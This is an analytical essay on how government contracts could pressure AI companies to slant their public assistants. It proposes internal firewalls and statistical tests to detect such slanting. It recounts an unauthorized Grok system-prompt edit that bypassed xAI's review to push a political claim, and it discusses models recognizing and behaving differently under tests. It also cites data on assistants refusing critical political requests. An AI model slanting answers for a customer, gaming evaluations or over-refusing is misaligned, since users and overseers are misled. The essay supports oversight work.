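Voice of America (VOA) has broadcast news abroad at the US government's expense since 1942. A 10 percent cap would be meaningless for VOA because its money comes from Congress. The International Broadcasting Act instead requires officials to respect the "professional independence and integrity" of VOA and its sister networks. Unlike the audit and rating rules, which restrict the organization receiving the money, this law restricts the people who control the money.

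The law faced a serious test in 2020, when Michael Pack, the new head of VOA's parent agency, investigated what he regarded as bias against President Trump among VOA journalists. VOA's program director and five executives whom Pack had suspended sued. Their complaint, *Lawsuit against US Agency for Global Media and CEO Michael Pack* (2020), compares the legal firewall with the one that protects journalists in private newsrooms from corporate interference.

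On November 20, 2020, Judge Beryl Howell issued a preliminary injunction that, while the case continued, barred Pack and the agency from interfering in the networks' personnel decisions, communicating with their journalists or investigating their journalism, except as the law and internal procedures allowed (D'Alesandro, 2021, *Turner v. U.S. Agency for Global Media*). Howell also rejected the agency's argument that the networks' journalists had no First Amendment rights because the government paid their salaries. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had urged her to hold that their rights equaled those of other journalists, but by its account she declined.

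The executives could point to a law written to protect their work and to the visible record Pack had left of suspensions and investigations. An AI company's staff would lack these advantages. No comparable American law requires an official who buys chatbots to respect the independence of the public version.

The government then threatened VOA's existence. On March 14, 2025, President Trump ordered the parent agency to cut back to the minimum the law required. The agency put nearly all of VOA's staff on leave the next day, and most broadcasts stopped. *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*, published by Save VOA, a campaign to restore the broadcaster, links to several lawsuits that followed. In one, employees and their allies sought a return to work, and in another, journalists sued to protect VOA's reporting from interference.

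VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz, also sued after Kari Lake, whom Trump had put in charge at the agency, tried to remove him. In November 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the firing was illegal (Katz, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*). Congress had required an advisory board to approve any removal of the director. Moore (2026) points out in *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America*, a commentary on the conservative site RedState, that Trump had already fired the board. That left nobody to approve a removal, so firing the board made it harder to remove Abramowitz lawfully.

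Abramowitz won about 20 months after the shutdown began. The law protected his job better than it protected VOA's audience, many of whom had no broadcasts in the meantime. A firewall against editorial interference doesn't guarantee continued government funding, which a broadcaster with no other income needs to operate. An AI company with a large private business can survive losing its government contracts, which is why its degree of dependence matters.

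### The dependence arithmetic

In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its Pentagon agreement of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million. The table compares that ceiling with the company's revenue in each period, assuming the Pentagon spent the full amount within that period.

| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | $200 million as a share |
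|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | 14.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 1.2% |
| One year at the latest quarter's pace | $68 billion | 0.3% |

The last row is the fairest comparison with the American rating rule because that rule uses a full year's revenue. At that pace, a government would have to spend $6.8 billion a year, or 34 such agreements, to reach 10 percent. Exceeding 15 percent would take more than $10.2 billion. Even in 2025, the agreement would have been about 3.6 percent of a year's revenue at that quarter's pace.

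These low shares are reassuring. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, lost the work, and still grew quickly. A company that earned half its income from defense contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

The result also depends on what counts as one customer. Ten agencies that each supply 2 percent of revenue would each pass a 10 percent test, but a president who can give orders to all ten controls 20 percent. Companies that report under US accounting standards must disclose any customer that supplies 10 percent or more of revenue, and they must treat the whole federal government as one customer. The standards count each state and each foreign government separately, which makes sense when their officials act independently. A company whose largest government customer supplies 9 percent of revenue doesn't have to disclose it under this rule.

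### What a percentage misses

Current revenue does not include contracts a company hopes to win, such as the sales that might have followed the $1 federal licenses of 2025, or private business that a government can drive away. Anthropic estimated its losses from the Pentagon's measures in the billions of dollars. Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of the original agreement, but it would be only about 3 percent of a year's revenue at the latest pace, still below the 10 percent threshold.

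A government can also put pressure on a news outlet by threatening another company's revenue. In 2019 Amazon sued the first Trump administration over a $10 billion military cloud contract that had gone to Microsoft. According to the Brennan Center, Amazon alleged that the decision was retaliation against its founder, Jeff Bezos, at a time when Trump was unhappy with critical reporting in The Washington Post, which Bezos owns. The suit ended after the Pentagon drew up a new contract and gave Amazon a share, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. If it was, the government used a cloud contract to punish a newspaper, and a test of the newspaper's own revenue would have found no dependence on that contract.

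Governments also regulate the companies they buy from. They can delay a permit for a data center, open an investigation or restrict exports. The owner of the Argentine newspaper Clarín, for example, needed cable television licenses. A rough estimate of what a company risks by displeasing an official would add these possibilities together:

exposure = C + p × F + q × R

C is the value of current contracts the official could cancel, F is the value of a future contract, and R is the cost of an unfavorable regulatory decision. If the company refuses, its chance of winning the future contract falls by p and the chance of the unfavorable decision rises by q.

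Suppose an AI company would lose a $200 million contract if it refused an official's request. Refusing would also cut its chance of winning a $10 billion program from 30 to 10 percent and raise the chance of a permit delay costing $5 billion from 2 to 10 percent. The company's exposure is then $200 million + 0.2 × $10 billion + 0.08 × $5 billion, or $2.6 billion. In this invented example, the official could have 13 times as much leverage as the contract's value alone would suggest.

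If separate officials handled the contract, the future program and the permit, an angry procurement officer could threaten only the first $200 million. If one official controlled all three, the company would have to consider the full $2.6 billion. In the Anthropic dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held several such powers at once. In California, by contrast, different officials bought ChatGPT licenses and sued OpenAI.

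Nobody outside the company could calculate this exposure reliably, and even its executives would be guessing at the probabilities. A revenue threshold is still useful because an auditor can check it, but a company below it may be under strong pressure. The ban on auditors keeping their audit clients' books avoids this problem because it applies whatever the fee. A ban on bargaining over the public assistant's answers could likewise cover both a $1 license and a $200 million contract.

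## A firewall inside an AI company, part by part

A company can write a one-sentence rule against bargaining over its public assistant's answers, but someone has to enforce that rule when a government deal is close to renewal. AI companies have published a lot about how their models should behave, but much less about which employees may change that behavior and for what reasons. A firewall against the influence of government revenue mostly has to govern those employees.

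### What companies have promised

OpenAI's Model Spec, in a section called "No other objectives", forbids the assistant to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI". In its example, the assistant should tell a user who is short of money and asks about upgrading that the free plan may be enough. Another rule, "Don't have an agenda", forbids steering people through selective emphasis or by refusing to engage with controversial topics. That would cover both a weak leaflet about the hospital and an outright refusal to write one. The assistant should also generally argue for any point of view on request, such as support for a three-story limit on city buildings.

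These are instructions to the model, and people at the company can slant the model even while it obeys them. If a training team rewarded gentler answers about ministries because a contract was coming up, the finished model would write a gentle leaflet because it had learned to, not because it was pursuing revenue. OpenAI partly covers this by also treating the section as a commitment that the company itself intends to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. But outsiders can't easily check an intention, and the rule mentions revenue and upselling but not government customers.

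Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly for the model itself, asks Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm to Anthropic, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight in what it tells people. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should help with one about Anthropic. Losing a government contract is also a financial harm, so the exception could let contract revenue influence Claude's answers unless Anthropic reads it narrowly. Anthropic promises to use the system cards it publishes with new models to report where Claude's behavior differs from what the company intended.

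Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Exceptions are reasonable for a separate government version, as long as they apply only to that version. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, begins *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* by asking how and when Anthropic will amend the document. A customer's money could have the most influence when Anthropic makes those amendments.

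Microsoft's draft is newer and binds the company less. Microsoft opened Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for six weeks of public comment on September 14, 2026. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models.

*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the code ranks above the policies of "operators", the organizations that build products on Microsoft's models, and that operators' policies rank above users' preferences. If a health ministry ran a public chatbot on one of these models, its policies would outrank the preferences of the woman with the leaflet, within the limits of the code. The ranking also wouldn't release Microsoft from a contract term on the model's behavior that it had already signed.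 Microsoft isn't training its models on the draft code yet.

According to Microsoft's *Achieving our mission*, when a government requires the company to remove content, it verifies that the demand is valid and binding. But a procurement officer who mentions that the minister disliked an answer hasn't made a legal demand, so Microsoft may never run that check.

xAI has published something more concrete, the system prompts that Grok actually receives. It started doing so after someone secretly changed one.

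### How an edit got past xAI's review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited the system prompt of the Grok account that answers people on X. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to xAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The topic was an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, and the reported instruction required Grok to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated".

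Users noticed the same day because Grok replies in public and people who had asked about baseball were getting answers about South Africa. Two days after the edit, xAI announced that the change had violated its policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had circumvented the company's existing review. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that xAI didn't disclose who made it.

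The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review. It also promised a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

The edit was easy to detect because it was so clumsy that it turned up even in a reply about baseball. A narrower instruction, such as one to add the government's reasons whenever someone criticized a particular health ministry, would have been visible only to people asking about that ministry.

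An earlier edit came closer to protecting a government. In February 2025, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI again blamed an unauthorized change. Musk was running xAI and advising Trump at the time. Nothing shows that the government asked for the edit or that money was involved, but it shows how easily a company can shield a sitting president from criticism in an assistant used by millions.

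"Unauthorized change" can also become a convenient explanation. When Grok later expressed doubt about how many Jews the Nazis had murdered, xAI attributed that to the May edit too, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. One instruction can affect unrelated answers, so the explanation may be true, but nobody outside xAI could confirm it without a full record of changes.

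Publishing the prompts didn't prevent a later problem. In July 2025 the published prompts included an instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line after Grok posted racist replies, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). This time outsiders could read the instruction and argue about it, but only after it was in use.

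### Who decides, and what sales staff may sign

A firewall needs one named person who is responsible for behavior policy and works outside sales and government relations. This person decides how the assistant handles political requests and must be able to explain each decision. OpenAI instead has a broad group approve its Model Spec, which brings in more expertise. But if a rule on campaigning became stricter in the month a government contract was renewed, there might be no single person responsible for explaining the change.

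An owner mainly blocks pressure that colleagues pass on from a customer. Staff who deal with governments can still give advice, but only in writing. If the owner controls only the policy, those staff could get around the owner by changing a filter, the ranking of search sources or the way reviewers interpret a usage rule. The owner's authority therefore has to cover all of these.

The company should also refuse any contract term that requires a change to the public assistant or pays more if one happens. This rule helps sales staff, who can tell a customer that they have no authority to discuss such changes.

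The most likely way around this ban is vague wording, such as the duty in the final GSA clause to "train" a model for objectivity. A careful supplier would add a sentence saying it will meet such duties in the customer's own version of the model and doesn't have to change any other version. A supplier could still evade the ban by making a spoken promise or by changing the shared model before it bids.

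The ban also can't work for a deal like South Korea's, in which the government is buying a chatbot for the public. In such a deal, the company could instead publish every term that affects answers and keep its ordinary assistant available in the country.

Officials seldom put threats or hints in a contract, so the company also needs a log of every government request about the assistant's behavior. Each entry would record who asked, when, what they wanted and what the company did. The log should include phone calls, remarks at conferences and requests from agencies that buy nothing.

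Most entries in the log would be harmless, such as a complaint that the assistant gives the wrong deadline for a benefit. The log would protect those requests too, by showing that a correction had an ordinary reason. An official could evade the log by speaking only to someone who won't write anything down, most likely a senior executive. Requiring whoever receives a request to log it within two days, whatever their rank, makes that riskier, because an unlogged call that comes out later is a clear violation.

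### Keeping a customer's changes with that customer

The company should first try to meet a government's request with a system prompt or filter that applies only to that government's version of the assistant. If that isn't enough, it can train a separate copy of the model or decline. This separation keeps changes the government asks for from affecting other users, but not changes the company makes on its own initiative.

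Employees would probably breach the firewall more often for convenience than in bad faith. Engineers who have collected examples of the answers a ministry prefers might add them to the training data for the next general model, because one dataset is easier to maintain than two. A year later, nobody may remember where the examples came from. If the company labels training data with the customer it was collected for, the owner can review that data before it goes into a shared model.

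Separate versions also need some limits of their own. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive in an open market. That argument is sensible for recipe apps but works less well for a government's official chatbot, because people can't apply for a passport anywhere else.

### Two approvals and a public record

xAI already had a review process when someone changed Grok's prompt, but that person could get around it. Two-person approval works only if the software rejects any edit that lacks a second approval, at any hour and from any employee, including the founder. It blocks the quick, quiet change that one person could make the night before a contract signing.

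The second reviewer must also be free to reject a change. If each reviewer would approve 20 percent of improper changes, and the two judge independently, only 4 percent would get through. The rate could be far higher if both report to a manager who wants the change, so the second reviewer should come from another part of the company.

Emergencies need an exception. If users find a way to get bomb-making instructions at 3 a.m., one engineer should be able to block it without a second person's approval. The block could expire after 72 hours unless someone else approves it, so that an emergency filter doesn't become a permanent policy.

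The company should then publish what it changed, when and why. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, though other labs keep theirs private, according to Lawfare. A list of updates that ends with "a few other small changes", as OpenAI's did in August 2026, isn't enough, because those changes could include a stricter reading of the campaigning rule.

A company can publish a prompt word for word, but changes made in post-training can't be quoted that way, so the record would have to contain test results, such as how often the old and new models refused the same request about each of 20 governments. OpenAI already releases Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios for checking whether its models follow the Model Spec, and it could add requests like these.

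Staff could still evade the record by splitting one large change into ten small ones and giving "quality" as the reason for each. Comparing the current assistant with the version from a year earlier would catch some of these cases.

### Pay, job moves and appeals

Nobody who sets the assistant's behavior should have a bonus or a performance review that depends on government sales. Newspapers keep editors away from sales targets for the same reason. This rule removes one cause of anticipatory compliance, but a manager can still promote people who help those sales, and promotions are harder to trace to a particular contract.

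Shares are harder to deal with, because AI companies commonly pay staff partly in equity. Suppose investors value a company at ten times its revenue. A $5 million contract would then add $50 million to its value, and an employee who owns 0.01 percent would gain $5,000 on paper. A program worth $1 billion a year would add $1 million to the same employee's stake. The company can't remove this financial interest without changing how it pays everyone, but it can avoid adding a bonus on top and ask the owner and the reviewers to hold little stock.

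Recusal rules cover people who move between governments and the company. Someone who worked for the health ministry last year shouldn't decide how the assistant treats it, and neither should someone who is applying for a job there. The EU's two-year wait for audit partners is a reasonable model. Recusal can deprive the company of useful knowledge, since a former ministry official may be the only person who knows that a published figure is out of date. The company can let that person give written advice without taking part in the decision.

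A recused employee can still drop hints to a deputy, and staff don't always disclose that they are looking for a new job. When a policy employee leaves to work for a government, the company should review that person's decisions from the previous year, much as rating agencies do when an analyst joins a company they rated.

The last component is a board committee that hears appeals. The owner could appeal if the chief executive overruled a decision, and so could an employee who believed revenue had influenced a change. Committee members should have no role in sales, and they need to see the log directly rather than management's summary of it. This is the only component aimed at pressure from the top. A chief executive could weaken it by choosing friendly directors or by acting so quickly that the committee meets only after the contract is signed. The committee therefore needs the power to suspend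 a change while it considers an appeal.

### The ministry's renewal, from sales call to decision

Suppose the health ministry's chatbot contract is worth $5 million a year and expires in two months. A procurement officer calls the account manager to ask that the ministry's staff chatbot quote official guidance first and decline party-political work. The officer also mentions that the minister has seen leaflets the public assistant wrote about hospital closures, and that it would help if they were "more balanced" before the ministry signs.

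The account manager logs the call. The request about the staff chatbot goes to the team that runs government versions, which adds two lines to the ministry's system prompt that afternoon. On the leaflets, the account manager replies that the public assistant isn't part of the negotiation and that the ministry can report factual errors through the same form everyone else uses.

If the owner of behavior policy reads the log, they learn that an important customer is unhappy, which is the message the officer wanted to send. A compliance officer could instead keep the log and pass on only checkable claims, without the customer's name.

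The ministry uses the form to report that the leaflets put its consultants' fees at $12 million, while its published accounts show $9 million. The company checks the accounts, confirms the error and corrects the figure for everyone. The woman's next leaflet has the correct figure and is just as forceful.

Three weeks later, a policy employee who has read about the renewal in the news proposes extending the ban on scaled campaigning to leaflets about ministries. The proposal doesn't mention the contract, and the employee may be sincere. The second reviewer asks for a test. Under the stricter reading, the assistant refuses 60 percent of requests for such leaflets, up from 4 percent, for all 20 governments tested. The proposal doesn't favor this ministry, but it would make the assistant much less useful to people who want to criticize any government. The owner rejects it because one person's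 leaflet isn't a mass campaign.

With a week left, the minister calls the chief executive, who logs the call and tells the owner to pause leaflets about hospitals until the ministry has signed. The owner appeals. The board committee suspends the order the same day, then cancels it after hearing both sides.

The ministry may still sign, since its staff have the chatbot they asked for. It may also switch to a competitor with a more agreeable assistant, and the firewall can't prevent that. The company would then lose $5 million a year for following its own rules. Its directors need to accept that possibility before the call comes, because accepting it will be much harder with a week left.

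### Objections

Separate versions cost money, so changing the shared model can be cheaper for a small contract, as in the earlier example. But customers should pay for what they order. If the ministry wants different training, the company can quote it the full cost of a separate model, and the ministry may find that a system prompt is good enough.

This answers the objection for large companies, and Anthropic has already built separate models for national security customers. It only partly answers the objection for a start-up whose only large client is one ministry. That company may not have enough staff for independent reviewers, let alone a second model. It could still refuse terms about the public assistant, keep a log and publish its prompts, all of which cost very little.

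Another objection is that elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how an influential assistant behaves, because voters can remove a minister but not the person in charge of behavior policy at an AI company. This objection is serious, and a firewall shouldn't stop a company from obeying the law. A parliament passes a rule on election information in public, the rule applies to every company, and courts can review it. A procurement officer's request for gentler leaflets has none of these safeguards, even if the officer's government won its election by a wide margin.

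So the objection fails as a defense of influence through contracts. It still shows that a firewall can protect the company's decisions from a ministry without making them democratic. OpenAI collects public feedback on its Model Spec and has revised the document in response, but it still decides which feedback to accept.

Anticipatory compliance is harder to prevent, because employees can act on what they think a government customer wants without being told. A firewall can keep renewal dates and customers' complaints away from the people who set the assistant's behavior, but policy employees at any AI company could still read in the news about what happened to Anthropic in February 2026.

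The best reply is that a firewall can work by examining what people did, without anyone knowing what they were thinking. A proposal must have a written reason and pass a test across many governments, so an employee who wants to protect one ministry has to find a rule that favors it and still passes. This should catch much favoritism toward a single customer. The objection still holds in part, because these checks won't catch a company that becomes more cautious about criticism of every government at once. That change would please all its government customers and look even-handed in a paired test. In the imaginary renewal, only the owner's judgment stopped such a change.

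The objection about the chief executive still mostly holds. Mowshowitz pointed out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that anyone at the platform level, then the top of OpenAI's chain of command, could change the other rules. The later version of the spec puts fixed "root" rules above any system message, but OpenAI writes those too. A company's chief executive can likewise replace the owner, rewrite the approval procedure or ask the board for different directors.

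Boards don't always win such fights. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had voted to fire him lost their seats. That dispute wasn't about government contracts, but a committee that overruled a popular chief executive on one might face the same revolt. If a company's founder controls most of the votes, the committee could do little more than advise.

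The firewall can make interference harder to hide. A chief executive who could otherwise suggest a small change to one trusted engineer would have to overrule a named person, leave an entry in the log and defend the order to directors, or else break several written rules in front of witnesses. Some executives would interfere anyway, and the public would find out only if somebody outside could detect the change in the assistant's answers or somebody inside was willing to report it.

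## Testing the assistant from outside

A researcher with an ordinary account can ask an AI company's assistant to criticize two governments and count how often it refuses. Doing this many times, before and after one of the governments becomes a customer, can reveal a change that the company hasn't announced. The researcher still can't see the company's contracts or its log of government requests.

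### Paired tests

A paired test gives an assistant the same request about two governments. For example, a researcher could ask for a leaflet arguing that the health ministry misled a town about the cost of closing its hospital, then repeat the request with only the country changed. The researcher has to send each request several times, because an assistant can refuse once and comply a minute later.

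Changing the country can also change the facts. If one ministry has a record of misleading the public, a harsher leaflet about it may be accurate. Putting the same cost figures into both requests leaves the model less to fill in from memory. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test that uses paired questions about international conflicts, had a related problem. In 260 cases, a model rejected the premise of a question for only one of the two countries, and 56 of these objections concerned the country's status. Some of them may have been correct.

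Matching whole events is harder still. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) paired 32 questions about subjects sensitive in China with questions about Western parallels. For example, it matched the Tiananmen massacre with the Kent State shootings. These events differ enormously in scale, so a model could reasonably describe them differently. As a check, the study put all 64 questions to Gemini 3.1 Flash, which answered every one neutrally, so the wording alone doesn't force a model to refuse.

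To catch weak leaflets as well as refusals, the researcher also needs human or AI graders to compare the strength of the leaflets' arguments and check whether any include an unrequested defense of the ministry. Replacing the countries' names with "Country A" and "Country B" before grading keeps the graders' opinions of those countries out of the scores.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask the model to argue for the Democrats' health policy, and the other for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused.

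In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 Maverick 66. Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so the conditions weren't equal.

Anthropic's model was also grading its own answers. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. Human graders agreed only 85 percent of the time in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader could pass a weak leaflet in the same way.

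OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and refusing political questions without a valid reason. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models. OpenAI then applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of answers showed any sign of political bias.

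We can learn little about any particular government from that last figure, because most people ask ChatGPT about other things. If one answer in 100,000 concerned a certain health ministry and ChatGPT slanted all of those answers, they would still be only 0.001 percent of the total.

Neither company compared how its assistant treats different governments. Anthropic focused on American politics and acknowledged that it hadn't assessed international contexts. OpenAI took its topics from US party platforms and cultural disputes, and it left out answers that rely on web search. A good score on such a test doesn't show that a model handles requests about foreign governments well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 percent of the requests in Anthropic's test, but it refused 59 percent of the requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive governments in the Oversight Board's test.

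*Clash of Languages* (2026) has since applied Anthropic's kind of grading to 12,318 pairs of requests in several languages, which also set supporters of a position against opponents. Its grader gives the same mark for helping both sides as for declining both, so a model that refused to criticize any government would look even-handed on that measure. Anthropic has published its requests and its instructions for graders, and outsiders could start from these to build a version that compares governments.

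### Before and after a contract

A paired test at one moment can't separate the effect of money from everything else that distinguishes two governments. It is more informative to compare how much the refusals change. Economists call this method difference in differences:

effect = (P₁ − P₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

P₀ is the share of critical requests about the paying government that the assistant refuses before the contract, and P₁ is the share it refuses afterward. C₀ and C₁ are the shares for similar governments that pay the company nothing, measured on the same dates. An invented example:

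| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying government | 14% | 22% | +8 points |
| Similar governments that don't pay | 15% | 18% | +3 points |
| Difference in differences | | | +5 points |

The company may have made its assistant more cautious about politics in general, which would explain the 3-point rise. The remaining 5 points are specific to the paying government.

This reasoning assumes that, without the contract, refusal rates for both kinds of government would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that directly, but several rounds of testing before the contract would show whether the two rates had been moving together. The comparison governments should also resemble the customer in language, press freedom and laws on criticizing officials, all of which may affect refusals. If a comparison government is an undisclosed customer, a real effect could look smaller.

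A company might soften its assistant's answers about the government before it bids for a contract. If researchers started testing only a week before the signing, their "before" answers would then already include the change, and the estimated effect of the contract would be close to zero. Testing should therefore start before the government invites bids and continue through the signing and the first renewal.

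Researchers who want to compare an assistant's answers before and after a government deal need to save the earlier answers at the time, because the model may not be available later. For Malta's ChatGPT deal, that meant saving answers before May 2026. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested four models in September 2025 and returned a year later. Providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third model from the service Facchini had used. Regular archives would help. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, put more than 12,000 election questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 and published the responses.

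### How many answers the test needs

Suppose the refusal rate is 14 percent, as it was for permissive jurisdictions in the Oversight Board's test, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 19 percent. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of independent answers needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.14 and p₂ is 0.19. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so the test would give a false alarm 5 percent of the time if nothing had changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The result is 7.84 × 0.2743 / 0.0025, or about 860 answers per group.

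A difference-in-differences comparison has four cells (two kinds of government, before and after), and each adds random variation. With three cells at 14 percent and one at 19, the sum in the brackets grows from 0.2743 to 0.5151, and the required sample rises to about 1,600 answers per cell.

Repeating prompts raises it again. An assistant that refuses a request once will probably refuse it the next time, so the second answer adds less information than a new request would. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

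1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With five repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3.

| Design | Answers per cell | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, independent answers | 860 | 1,720 |
| Four cells, independent answers | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Four cells, each prompt repeated five times | 4,800 | 19,200 |

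The last row requires 960 different prompts in each cell. Repeating each prompt more often hardly helps, since even unlimited repeats would still require 800 prompts. Rewording prompts doesn't help much either. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote six paraphrases of most questions but counted each set as one independent unit. The researcher therefore needs hundreds of distinct requests, perhaps made by combining ten formats, such as leaflets, petitions and speeches, with nearly a hundred government decisions.

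The factor of 3 is conservative if testers send the same prompts before and after the contract. Each prompt then serves as its own baseline, so a prompt that the assistant always refuses can't make it look as if its behavior changed. Kaplan cites research in which comparisons of this kind were several times more powerful.

The Oversight Board's data are far too limited for this purpose. For any one model and government, they contain at most 40 answers to eight prompts requesting critical material.

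Collecting more answers doesn't make up for testing too few governments. Even with ten thousand answers about two countries, a difference between them may be due to something unrelated to the contract that happened in one of them. *Poli-Bias* dealt with a similar problem by recalculating its margins of error with pairs of countries as the unit. In a contract study, the researcher could test the customer alongside 19 similar governments that don't pay the company. If the contract had no effect and the customer were otherwise like the rest, there would be only a 1 in 20 chance that the assistant's refusals rose most on questions about the customer.

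### Other reasons for a change

Model updates are the most likely source of a false alarm. Facchini had models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. The one model still available a year later had the same name and received the same prompts, but its overall pattern of bias had changed significantly. For example, an apparent preference for founders with French names had disappeared. No single change passed Facchini's strictest test, so the evidence for an overall change is stronger than the evidence for any particular one. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested a ChatGPT-5 model twice in two months and, according to Kaplan, found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed.

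An update that affects every government equally cancels out in the formula, but one that makes the assistant more careful about monarchies, for example, cancels out only if the comparison governments are monarchies too. Frequent testing also helps, because it shows when the change happened. Cen and colleagues saw GPT-4o's answers shift abruptly on October 2, 2024, which matches a known update. But several Claude and GPT models had also shifted on September 3, and nobody has explained why. A researcher studying a contract signed that week could easily have attributed the shift to the contract.

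News can change an assistant's answers without any decision by the company. If a scandal breaks at a ministry in the same month it buys chatbot licenses, an assistant that searches the web will find new accusations and denials. Turning off search during the test removes some of this effect.

New training data can cause the same problem more slowly, because the next model learns from months of new articles about the ministry, including any the government paid for. To allow for both problems, the researcher can run the whole test on an assistant from a rival company that has no contract with that government. If refusals about the ministry rise at both companies, the news or the web is a better explanation than the contract. This third comparison doubles the number of cells to eight and raises the requirement to about 3,100 independent answers in each.

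Testing many governments produces false alarms by chance. If a researcher tests 20 governments at the 5 percent level and nothing has changed, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a "significant" effect. The researcher can avoid this by naming one government and one contract date in advance. Otherwise each government needs a stricter threshold, and for 20 governments the simplest correction nearly doubles the required sample.

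**The app and the programming interface (API)** can give different answers. Researchers usually prefer the API, through which developers send requests from their own software, because it is faster. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On a test of whether a model sides with the user regardless of the facts, the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 28 points. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts barely reduced the differences.

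A gap of 3.4 points is uncomfortably close to the 5 points in the example, although these weren't tests of political refusals. Using the same route before and after the contract would solve the problem if the gap stayed constant, but it may not. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health answers, found that several differences between the app and the interface reversed when the underlying model changed. The public uses the app, so the main test should run there. At the limit Wang and colleagues set themselves, 150 requests every three hours, 19,200 answers would take 16 days. They warn that companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of the app, even for research.

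An assistant's settings can also affect test results. Kaplan trained a small model on harmful medical advice to see whether its behavior would change in other areas. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers hardly changed until harmful advice made up 90 percent of the training set. With reasoning turned off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A researcher who tested only an assistant's slower "thinking" mode might therefore miss a change that users see in the fast mode.

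A model that recognizes a test could behave better than usual during it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. This measures how well models can recognize tests when asked, but they may not act on that ability. In Kaplan's experiments, the questions that looked most like tests showed as much change as the others.

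A single request for a leaflet looks like ordinary use, but a thousand requests from one account don't, and the company could detect them even if the model didn't. Volunteers who each send a few requests in their own words would be harder to spot. They would also make the answers more variable, so the study would need to collect more answers.

### Asking the assistant why

If refusals rise after the contract and none of these explanations fits, the researcher won't know whether the ministry asked for the change, an employee guessed what it wanted, or the timing was a coincidence. The assistant's own explanation of why it refused is weak evidence.

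A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes a leaflet, by producing text that plausibly fits the conversation. It normally has no record of the meeting where staff tightened a rule, or of the training examples that taught it to refuse. Kaplan adds that a model's description of itself comes from the same parameters that may have been changed.

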